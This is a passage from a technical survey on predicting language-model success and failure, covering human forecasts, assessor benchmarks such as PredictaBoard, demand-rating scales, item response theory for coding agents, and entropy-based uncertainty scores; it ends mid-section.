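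In practice, the people who predict most systems' behavior are users, because they decide what to ask. In August 2023 Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, a game in which players estimated the chance that GPT-4, as first released, would answer each of 28 questions correctly. On a results page that Carlini published, other players' log loss averaged about 1.40 over all the questions, worse than the 0.69 that a constant 50 percent forecast would score. Their average was better than 0.69 on only two questions, one of which asked for the capital of France.

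That number may make the players look worse than they were. If only a fifth of them had put 0.1 percent on the actual outcome, those predictions alone would have brought the average loss to about 1.38. Carlini also asked visitors to submit questions that revealed surprising abilities or weaknesses, so the set was probably harder to predict than everyday requests. The game is better evidence that players were overconfident than that they couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones.

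*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) surveyed how people form these expectations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. The researchers then focused on more informative pairs and collected 18,972 responses across 79 tasks. A small language model could predict which pairs would change people's estimates, with an AUROC of 0.81.

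Vafa and colleagues then used that small model to stand in for human beliefs about eight real language models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right. It came last when the threshold was 99 percent and trusting a wrong answer was penalized much more heavily. The eight scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so that ranking is weak evidence.

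Their theoretical point is stronger. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets only right answers. If the same user assumes that the second can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. The second model still gives twice as many right answers, so it is the worse choice only if the harm from a wrong answer exceeds the benefit of a right one.

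One reason for such mistakes is that people expect problems that are hard for them to be hard for AI too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82 percent and people 67 percent, and ChatGPT's success on a problem did not correlate with how hard people found it. Participants nevertheless predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on problems that people found harder. In a later experiment, the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 55 percent of participants chose this policy when the AI had a name and a typing effect, compared with 73 percent when the researchers presented it as a black box.

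In a broader study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did find that models were less accurate on tasks that were harder for people. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-processing tasks. The pattern may have been clearer than on the school problems because the tasks covered a wider range of difficulty, including sums of up to 100 digits. But even at the easiest levels the models usually made some errors, so users had few areas where they could safely stop checking.

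When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers, participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could recognize as difficult. Model errors and human oversights were both rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which removed a useful warning.

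These models are now several generations old, and the difficulty of a question for humans appears to have become a poorer guide to how models will do on it. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, which have official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Those rates explained 27 percent of the variation in average model accuracy across questions when models used little or no reasoning, and 18 percent when they reasoned at length. Some models with nearly equal scores failed on different kinds of questions, one on those that students found hard and another on those they found easy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also found that the questions humans find hard and the questions models find hard diverge as reasoning improves.

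People have similar trouble predicting how a chatbot will behave. *Neural Transparency* (2025) asked participants to predict a chatbot's traits from the instructions they had given it. Their predictions correlated with the measured traits, but participants overestimated desirable traits and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. This optimism would matter most to people who rely on their own predictions to decide whether a chatbot is safe to use.

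### Whether capability removes the need

If models keep improving, prediction might become unnecessary. The agenda includes the limiting case of a system that always succeeds, which has an unpredictability of zero. Some models are already close to always succeeding on particular tests. Park and colleagues report 99.4 percent accuracy for a Gemini 3 Pro preview with extended reasoning, or about two wrong answers in 339. A forecast of "correct" every time would be hard to beat there.

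People also change what they ask as models improve. Zhou and colleagues point out that early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to rely on them, so an occasional failure on a short sum did more damage. Better performance also shifts the range of tasks where success is uncertain toward harder ones, where users have less experience and may be less able to check the answer.

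The remaining failures may also be harder to predict. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models at least 30 times on most questions and measured what share of their error came from inconsistency between runs. This share rose as models reasoned for longer. Among Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors in total, so a larger inconsistent share doesn't necessarily mean that unpredictable failures are more frequent.

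Whether predictability deserves priority then depends on costs. In the online shop example, a human check costs $5 and prevents a wrong refund that would cost $100. One agent is wrong on 40 percent of requests, but an assessor identifies every error, so the shop checks only those requests and spends an average of $2 per request. Another agent is wrong on only 5 percent, but nothing distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. It costs the shop $5 per request, whether the shop checks everything or accepts the losses. The second agent would be cheaper than the first only if its error rate fell below 2 percent.

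That advantage depends heavily on the assessor. If it misses one error in twenty, the first agent's cost rises from $2 to $3.90 per request, the same as that of a rival with a 3.9 percent error rate. With a perfect assessor, the advantage grows with the stakes. If a wrong refund cost $10,000, the unpredictable agent would have to err less than once in 5,000 requests to be cheaper. But at those stakes, an assessor that missed one error in twenty would be useless on its own, because its misses would cost $200 per request, while checking every request would cost the shop only $5 each.

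## PredictaBoard: scoring a model together with its assessor

A shop's savings from checking only the risky requests depend on both the agent's error rate and the assessor's ability to find the errors. PredictaBoard, the 2025 benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, combines the two by scoring a language model and an assessor as a pair. The score is the share of questions the pair can handle within a tolerated error rate.

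### How to build an assessor

Developers start with a set of questions that have known answers. They run the target model on each one and record a 1 for a success and a 0 for a failure. They also turn the text of each question into numbers, called features. These can be simple word counts or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that another program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier then learns which features go with success. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, write this as choosing the classifier *h* that minimizes

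Σ ℓ(h(f(p)), z),

where *f(p)* stands for the features of question *p*, *z* is the recorded result, ℓ is a loss such as log loss, and the sum runs over the training questions.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up weighted features and turns the total *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose an assessor for the shop's agent starts from 2.0, subtracts 1.5 if the claim is over $200 and adds 0.8 if the customer attached a photo. A large claim without a photo totals 0.5, which gives a 62 percent chance of a correct decision. A small claim with a photo totals 2.8, which gives 94 percent.

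The result of a single run is noisy, because a model that solves a question 70 percent of the time still fails in three runs out of ten. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* separates three possible targets for an assessor: success on one greedy run, the average success rate over sampled runs, and *pass@K*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of *K* samples is right. An assessor trained to predict one of these can be badly wrong about another, since a model that solves a question in 30 percent of its runs has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five.

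*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) pairs each question with different amounts of supporting evidence, estimates the model's success rate on each version from repeated answers, and trains an estimator to predict that rate before the model answers. The same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another, so an estimator trained on one model's answers may not accurately predict another model's success rate.

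### From one model to many

In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term "assessor" and proposed that every deployed AI system come with one. An assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability of result *r* when a system with profile π is given problem μ. Because the profile is an input, one assessor can cover many systems.

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an assessor of this kind for 26 models, four of them versions of GPT-3 and the rest from Google. The models had to reformat data, for example by converting dates to a common style. The GPT-3 example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* comes from this task. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Its inputs were mostly yes-or-no facts about the text, such as whether it contained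 an @ sign or started with a digit, along with details of the model such as its size. On the GPT-3 results it had an AUROC of 0.916. The probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer was a slightly better predictor, at 0.929, but computing it requires running GPT-3.

Some of that AUROC probably came from easy distinctions. The prompts contained between zero and ten worked examples, and GPT-3's accuracy varied widely with their number, so recognizing a prompt without examples helped. Recognizing weak models also helped, since the AUROC fell from about 0.92 to 0.87 when Zhou and colleagues left out the model's identity and size.

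According to the paper's counts, the 1 percent cut-off in that example removed about a fifth of the requests and raised GPT-3's accuracy from 55 percent on all requests to 69 percent on the rest. Such a cautious filter saves computing power, but a user who needs reliable answers still faces an error rate of 31 percent.

Schellaert and colleagues later applied assessors to BIG-bench, a much more varied set of language tasks, according to a review by Pacchiardi and colleagues. Collecting results remained a problem, because an assessor built for one model requires new results whenever a developer releases another model.

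*100 instances is all you need* proposes a "generic" assessor that needs far fewer results from each new model. It has the form h(g(m), f(p)), where *g(m)* is the list of model *m*'s successes and failures on 100 reference questions. The assessor learns from older models that have answered thousands of questions, and a new model only has to answer the 100. One of the two test collections had 37,529 reasoning questions and 14 OpenAI models, with four versions of GPT-4 treated as the new models. On questions like those in training, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than assessors trained on more than 21,000 of each GPT-4 version's own results. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as elaborate selection methods. However, an assessor for a single model lost little accuracy on familiar kinds of question when it was trained on 3,000 results instead of 21,000, so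 the generic assessor saves less testing than the comparison with 21,000 implies.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's overall benchmark score from a few questions. All of them got markedly worse for models stronger than those in the training data. This is a reason for caution about using a generic assessor on new models, because it also relies on new models succeeding and failing in similar ways to old ones. However, the paper tested predictions of overall scores rather than of single questions, and the GPT-4 versions in the 2024 study were also stronger than the older models the assessor was trained on.

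Every type of assessor generally did worse on unfamiliar questions. When Pacchiardi and colleagues held back a whole kind of question, such as arithmetic, some AUROCs fell below 0.4. Even assessors with thousands of results from the model in question did poorly on some of these tests. The embeddings may have captured a question's topic but not what made it hard for the model. The paper also suggests that the models' randomness may limit how well any assessor could do.

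### Accepting and rejecting questions

PredictaBoard scores a model and its assessor as a pair so that a model that always fails can't score well by being easy to predict. A pair with such a model has no questions it can safely accept, so it scores zero however good the assessor is. Developers can raise a pair's score by improving either the model or the assessor.

The score comes from a simple procedure. Sort the questions by the assessor's predicted chance of success and accept them one at a time, starting with the most promising. After each one, work out the accuracy of the answers accepted so far. The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots that accuracy against the share of questions still rejected. If a(k) is the accuracy on the *k* most promising of *N* questions, the *predictably valid region* at an error tolerance ε is

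region(ε) = the largest k/N for which a(k) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here are two invented models, each with its own assessor, on ten questions. Model A gets seven right and model B gets six. Each row accepts one more question from the top of that model's list:

| Accepted | Rejected | A's next answer | A's accuracy so far | B's next answer | B's accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
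| 2 | 80% | right | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
| 3 | 70% | right | 1.00 | right | 1.00 |
| 4 | 60% | wrong | 0.75 | right | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50% | right | 0.80 | right | 1.00 |
| 6 | 40% | right | 0.83 | wrong | 0.83 |
| 7 | 30% | right | 0.86 | wrong | 0.71 |
| 8 | 20% | right | 0.88 | wrong | 0.63 |
| 9 | 10% | wrong | 0.78 | right | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0% | wrong | 0.70 | wrong | 0.60 |

At a tolerance of 20 percent error, A is the better pair because it can accept eight questions, seven of which it answers correctly, while B can accept only six. At 10 percent, A's region shrinks from 80 percent of the questions to 30, because its assessor was confident about the fourth question on its list, which A got wrong. B's region only falls from 60 to 50 percent, so B is the better pair at this tolerance.

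A lenient tolerance lets a pair accept questions far down the list, where an accurate model has more right answers to offset early mistakes. Under a strict tolerance, the result depends almost entirely on the top of the list, where one confident mistake can end the region. The area under the curve doesn't show this difference because it summarizes all rejection rates in one number. Averaging the ten accuracies gives A an area of 0.86 and B an area of 0.84, which would favor A even for a user who can't accept more than 10 percent error.

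An operator can't use the region directly, because nobody knows the right answers to new requests. They have to choose a cut-off using past questions and hope it holds for new ones. Choosing the cut-off that looks best and then measuring accuracy on the same questions makes a pair look better than it is, especially with a small test. Like the validity envelope in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the region also limits only the average error, so it can include some questions that the assessor predicts the model will fail.

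### What 492 pairs could do

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models, including versions of GPT-4o from 2024. They built 12 assessors for each model by combining four text embeddings with three classifiers, for a total of 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained each assessor on its model's results on some questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and tested it on others. They also tested how well the assessors performed on unfamiliar questions, using BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had done poorly. This second test left out the GPT-4o versions, which had no BIG-Bench Hard results.

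Most pairs did little better than they would have with a constant or random forecast. The best assessors reached an AUROC of around 0.7, far below the 0.92 in the data-reformatting study. Differences between the tests could explain much of the gap. An MMLU-Pro assessor forecasts a single model, so it can't raise its AUROC by telling strong models from weak ones. The difficulty of an academic question may also be much harder to judge from its text than the difficulty of reformatting a date.

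Small language models fine-tuned as assessors did no better than the simple classifiers, so the classifiers' simplicity is not obviously the reason for the poor predictions. But a small model may also be unable to predict which questions a larger one will answer incorrectly. It is therefore unclear whether the text of a question contains too little information or the assessors failed to use it.

The best pairs on BIG-Bench Hard had smaller regions than the best pairs on MMLU-Pro, and they were different pairs. A company that chose its model and assessor from the MMLU-Pro ranking could therefore have chosen the wrong pair for unfamiliar requests.

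Later studies have tried to give the predictor better information. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes questions by the abilities they require. Like an assessor, *IntroLM* (2026) estimates the chance of a good output from the prompt alone, but the language model makes the estimate itself while processing the prompt.

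But access to the model's internals doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests how well one can predict, a few dozen tokens into a small reasoning model's reasoning, whether it will solve a computer-generated logic puzzle. A baseline using features of the question and the probabilities of the tokens so far had an AUROC of about 0.68, and predictions from the model's internal states did about as well. The puzzles all came from one generator, so the result may not carry over to more varied questions.

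### Why the region almost vanishes

PredictaBoard's main results use minimum accuracies of 80, 90 and 95 percent. At stricter levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that the region was close to zero. A calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 makes this likely. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves fixes the AUROC, and the shares of questions that a pair could accept are then:

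| Tolerated error | AUROC 0.7 | AUROC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 85% |
| 10% | 13% | 66% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 49% |
| 1% | less than 0.001% | 16% |

At an AUROC of 0.7, the two curves overlap so much that wrong answers appear even among the highest scores. When the allowed error rate drops from 20 to 5 percent, a model and assessor with this AUROC lose almost all of their accepted questions, while a pair with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps more than half. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and small departures matter most among the highest scores.

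Randomness in the model's answers can also leave the region empty. If a model has at least a 2 percent chance of failing on every question, any set of questions chosen by an assessor without access to the random draw will have an expected error rate of at least 2 percent, which is above a 1 percent limit. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a right answer then counts as a failure.

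Strict tolerances are also hard to verify. If a pair accepts 300 questions and gets them all right, that is just enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below 1 percent. A pair that accepts 1.2 percent of questions would need a test of 25,000 questions to accept 300.

### Accuracy and predictability in one number

Scoring a model together with its assessor solves the problem of the model that always fails, but the score again mixes accuracy and predictability. For a model with accuracy *c* on a large set of questions, a perfect assessor gives a region of c/(1 − ε), capped at 100 percent, because it accepts every right answer and then adds wrong ones until the error rate among accepted answers reaches the tolerance ε. An assessor that ranks at random gives a region of 100 percent if *c* is at least 1 − ε, and close to zero otherwise.

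At a tolerance of 10 percent, a model that is 92 percent accurate has a region of 100 percent even with a random assessor, which can't predict where the model will fail. A model that is 60 percent accurate and has a perfect assessor has a region of 67 percent. At a tolerance of 5 percent, the first model's region falls to almost nothing, while the second's is still 63 percent. The region at a 10 percent tolerance therefore can't be used to compare the assessors of models that score above 90 percent on a benchmark.

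Dividing each region by the one that a perfect assessor would reach removes some of this effect. On the ten questions above, at a 10 percent tolerance, a perfect assessor would accept only the right answers, seven for model A and six for model B. A's region of three questions is therefore 43 percent of its maximum, and B's region of five is 83 percent. The correction is incomplete, because an assessor with the same AUROC will usually find a larger region when the model makes fewer errors. It also doesn't help when the model's error rate is within the tolerance even without an assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention the alternative of a two-dimensional evaluation, which would measure accuracy and predictability separately. AUROC, Brier skill or Winkler's score could serve as the measure of predictability.

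How well a model does a task and how well its failures can be predicted may be correlated, even when the two are measured separately. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) gave four language models rows of data from 31 datasets, in areas such as finance and medicine, and asked them to predict a yes-or-no outcome. They tested whether answers with probabilities closer to 0 or 1 were more likely to be right. The AUROC for predicting failures this way ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 and was highest on the datasets where the model was good at the original task.

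That signal came from the models' own probabilities, and a model that can't separate likely borrowers from unlikely ones has little basis for assigning high confidence to the right cases. An outside assessor doesn't have this limitation, because it can learn that a model always fails on a certain kind of question. It therefore takes a separate test to find out whether accurate models are also easier for outside assessors to predict.

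The joint score suits a company deciding how many requests an agent can handle alone. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what a model will do, because when the assessor correctly predicts a failure, the only result is that the request is rejected.

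## Predicting success from what a task demands

Assessors built on embeddings often failed on unfamiliar kinds of questions, perhaps because embeddings capture a question's topic better than its difficulty. Two projects instead use a language model to rate each task's demands, such as how much specialist knowledge or how many reasoning steps it requires, and predict success from those ratings.

### Rating a question on 18 scales

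*General Scales*, which Zhou and colleagues first released in March 2025, describes each question with 18 ratings. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two are *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and *volume*, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75 percent for a multiple-choice question with four options.

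Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand). Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each. To make the scales comparable, roughly a tenth as many people should be able to manage each level as the level below it. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

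GPT-4o rates each question on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number, so a full set of ratings takes 18 requests per question. To check these ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and then resolved their larger disagreements through discussion. Their agreement averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o therefore applies the rubrics much as their authors do. Testing whether the ratings also capture what makes a question hard for a language model requires checking whether they predict success.

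### Reading abilities from success curves

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models on them. Accuracy ranged from 10 percent for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84 percent for o1, an early reasoning model.

With these ratings, we can plot a model's success rate against the level of a demand. The point for level 3 of natural-science knowledge, for example, uses only questions rated 3 or lower on every other scale, so that a harder demand elsewhere doesn't cause the failures. An S-shaped curve fitted to these points falls as the level rises, and the model's *ability* is roughly the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The model's profile consists of 18 such abilities.

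Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for natural-science knowledge. Its average accuracy on the questions used for that curve was 62 percent. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower the average to below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

### One question worked through

One of the questions, from a benchmark of medical calculations, concerns a 58-year-old man. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the question's demands. The last column gives Llama-3.1-405B's chance of meeting each demand on its own, calculated as 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − rating))) and assuming, for simplicity, that the model has an ability of 4.3 on every scale.

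| Rating | Scales | Chance of meeting each demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Applied-science knowledge | 33% |
| 4 | Natural-science knowledge | 57% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 79% |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal-science knowledge, volume | 91% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, judging what one knows | 96% |
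| 0 | The other five | 99% |

The simplest forecast in Zhou and colleagues' supplement combines these chances without any training. If *s* stands for the chance on each scale and *g* for the chance of guessing right, the version that ranked questions best is

forecast = [(Σ s^¼ + g^¼) / 19]⁴.

If nobody could guess the answer, *g* is zero. The fourth roots of the 18 chances add up to 17.28, so the forecast is (17.28/19)⁴, or 68 percent.

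That looks too high for a model with only a 33 percent chance of meeting the hardest demand. The formula averages that demand with 17 easier ones, even though good reading comprehension can't make up for missing medical knowledge. The formula also can't give a probability above (18/19)⁴, or 81 percent, for a question whose answer can't be guessed, however easy the question is. For Llama-3.1-405B, the formula still ranked questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.817, but its calibration error was 0.128.

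The main assessor instead learns from the target model's results. It is a random forest, trained separately for each target model, that takes the 19 numbers as input. A tree might first separate questions that need level-5 medical knowledge from the rest, then split each group again by another rating. The tree's forecast for a question is the target model's success rate on the training questions in the same group. Using the random forest raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-405B to 0.870 and cut the calibration error to 0.011.

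### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues compared this assessor with two that work from the question's text. One was a random forest using GloVe, a 2014 method for embedding single words, averaged over the question. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on familiar kinds of question, then on tasks left out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks left out. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate target models:

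| Assessor | Familiar: AUROC | ECE | New tasks: AUROC | ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

GloVe is weak by current standards, so the fine-tuned model is the more informative comparison. It ranked familiar questions as well as the ratings did, but it was worse calibrated and its performance dropped more on new benchmarks.

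The ratings also predict success much less well on new benchmarks. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and its assessor's scores follow the same bell curves as in the PredictaBoard calculation, an AUROC of 0.84 would let it handle about 30 percent of questions at a tolerated error of 5 percent. An AUROC of 0.75 would let it handle only about 7 percent. The AUROC fell most for the reasoning models. For o1, it fell from 0.853 on familiar questions to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826.

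Some of the 0.84 reflects how varied the questions were, since an assessor could gain by learning which of the 63 tasks were hard. Within a single benchmark, PredictaBoard's best assessors reached about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues found that atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar questions but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. These three numbers contain no information about the knowledge or reasoning involved. Six of the 19 numbers were enough for 0.811 on familiar questions, so the full set is partly redundant.

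### What the ratings leave unexplained

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to several causes. Models sometimes guess correctly or have memorized an answer, and their output can vary between runs. They can also respond differently to two phrasings of a question, but the assessor has to give both phrasings the same forecast if their ratings are the same. Mistakes in rating the questions and grading the answers add noise, so the researchers argue that their results understate how predictable the models are.

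The choice of questions has the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues removed 16 percent of the original questions because GPT-4o flagged the answer as wrong or the question as subjective or ambiguous. They later dropped about 12 percent because two grading models disagreed about whether answers were correct. These removals are sensible for measuring abilities, but a customer's request may well be ambiguous, and nobody screens it before it reaches the agent.

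Another limit is that the top level of the scale is too broad for the best models. The question set contained few questions at level 5, and the best models still answered many of them correctly. The ratings can't separate the hard questions these models can answer from those they can't, because both get a 5. Models have improved a lot since o1, so this problem is probably worse now. The paper proposes a second set of rubrics to divide the top level further.

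In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used 16 of the ratings to pick a small, varied sample of questions and estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark. With 0.25 percent of the questions in a popular collection of benchmarks, their estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. They also trained a small network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings, which avoids making 16 requests per question. Avoiding those requests matters for assessors too, because rating a question can cost more than running a small target model on it.

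### Item response theory for coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict which programming tasks an agent will complete. They start from *item response theory*, a method for analyzing exams that places test takers and questions on one scale. If θ is an agent's ability and β a task's difficulty, its simplest version gives

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

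An agent with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance of solving one of difficulty 2. A fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties from a table of which agents solved which tasks. These estimates depend on which agents and tasks are in the table, whereas the abilities in *General Scales* come from one model's results and a fixed rubric. The formula also gives each task a single difficulty, so it predicts that the same tasks will be hardest for every agent.

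In its standard form, the method can't forecast success on a new task, because a task that no agent has tried has no β. Ge and colleagues fill the gap with a second step. They describe each task with a list of features *f* and fit a linear formula to the known difficulties:

estimated β = w·f + b,

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The estimated difficulty of a new task then takes the place of β in the first formula. The features are 15 ratings, such as how complex the debugging would be and how much of the code the agent would need to understand. Claude Opus 4.6 supplies 12 of them, and GPT-5.4 supplies three after exploring the code itself. The best results on most benchmarks also used an embedding of the task and its solution.

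An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues give each part its own ability and add the two to get the agent's ability, θ = θ(model) + θ(scaffold). If a model contributes 0.8 and a scaffold 0.3, the agent has a 65 percent chance of success on a task of difficulty 0.5. Replacing the scaffold with one that contributes 0.9 raises that to 77 percent. This split makes it possible to combine results from benchmarks that tested the same models in different scaffolds.

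### Results on held-out coding tasks

The study used four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro ask agents to fix problems in real software projects, GSO asks them to make code faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has them work through a command line. These are the AUROCs on tasks left out of the training data:

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Ratings and embeddings | Difficulties fitted to all results |
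|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The first column is well above 0.5 even though it uses no information about the tasks, because the AUROC pools strong and weak agents. The 0.841 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.839 in *General Scales*, where each assessor forecasts a single model's results. The last column is a ceiling because it uses the results that the other predictors have to forecast.

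The 0.841 also depends on information that is rarely available outside a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the problem statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.786. Adding ratings of the existing code raised it to 0.797, then adding the tests that check the fix raised it to 0.833, and adding the correct solution raised it to 0.845. The 0.845 uses no embeddings, so it is the fair comparison for the 0.786. A company deciding whether to give an agent a new bug doesn't have the solution and may not have the tests, so it could expect an AUROC closer to 0.80.

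Predicting a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold was much easier. On SWE-bench Verified the AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a forecast based only on how many other agents had solved the task. The method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold missing from the training data. In a related test, using only the larger or the smaller of the model's and scaffold's abilities did almost as well as adding them, at 0.937 against 0.939, so the evidence for adding them is weaker than the SWE-bench Verified result might suggest. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

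### Raters, rubrics and new kinds of task

Both systems' performance depends on which model does the rating. When Ge and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 for the 12 ratings, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.835. On GSO it fell from 0.804 to 0.701, no better than using each agent's average success rate. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 was the better rater. No single model was best on every benchmark, so anyone who changes the rater needs to test the predictor again and probably retrain it.

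Ge and colleagues kept 15 of 28 rubric features because those 15 were useful across these same four benchmarks, so their results may be slightly optimistic. They also reworded some rubrics for different benchmarks, since "debugging" means something different when the goal is to speed up code that already works.

Predictions worsen most on new tasks in both studies. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth, ratings alone gave an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. Adding embeddings lowered these figures to 0.674 and 0.719, which fits the finding in *General Scales* that ratings transfer better than features taken from the text. The forecasts estimate how an agent tends to do on a task, not whether a particular run will succeed. For Terminal-Bench, where agents had several attempts, the main analysis counted only the majority result.

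The shop's refund requests would be a new kind of task for either system. Most would probably get similar ratings for reasoning and knowledge, so those ratings could help little in distinguishing the decisions the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. A rubric for how clearly the refund policy covers a case might help more, but the shop would have to write it and then collect enough past decisions to learn how much that clarity affects the agent's accuracy.

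## Token entropy and semantic entropy

Assessors and demand ratings estimate success from the task itself. Entropy scores instead measure how the target model spreads its probability over possible answers. *Token entropy* measures the spread over the next piece of text, and *semantic entropy* measures the spread over the meanings of the answers. Researchers developed these scores mainly to detect wrong answers, but the scores also describe how much a model's answers vary from run to run.

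### From one token to a whole answer

Token entropy is the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, of the model's probabilities for the next token. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. One bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss and equals about 0.69 nats. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the four candidate tokens have an entropy of 1.39 bits at temperature 1, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The entropy falls to 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.78 bits at temperature 2. The usual way to score a whole answer is to average H over its tokens.

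*Predictive entropy* applies the same formula to complete texts. If P(s) is the probability of text *s*, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then

predictive entropy = −Σ P(s) ln P(s),

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample several answers and average −ln P(s).

Longer texts have lower probabilities, which raises this average. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, a five-token answer has a probability of 59 percent and a twenty-token answer only 12 percent. *Length normalization* divides −ln P(s) by the number of tokens, so both answers score 0.105. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) says that this adjustment has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification. It is a poor choice for forecasting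 the exact text, because longer answers have more places where two runs can diverge.

### Two ways token measures mislead

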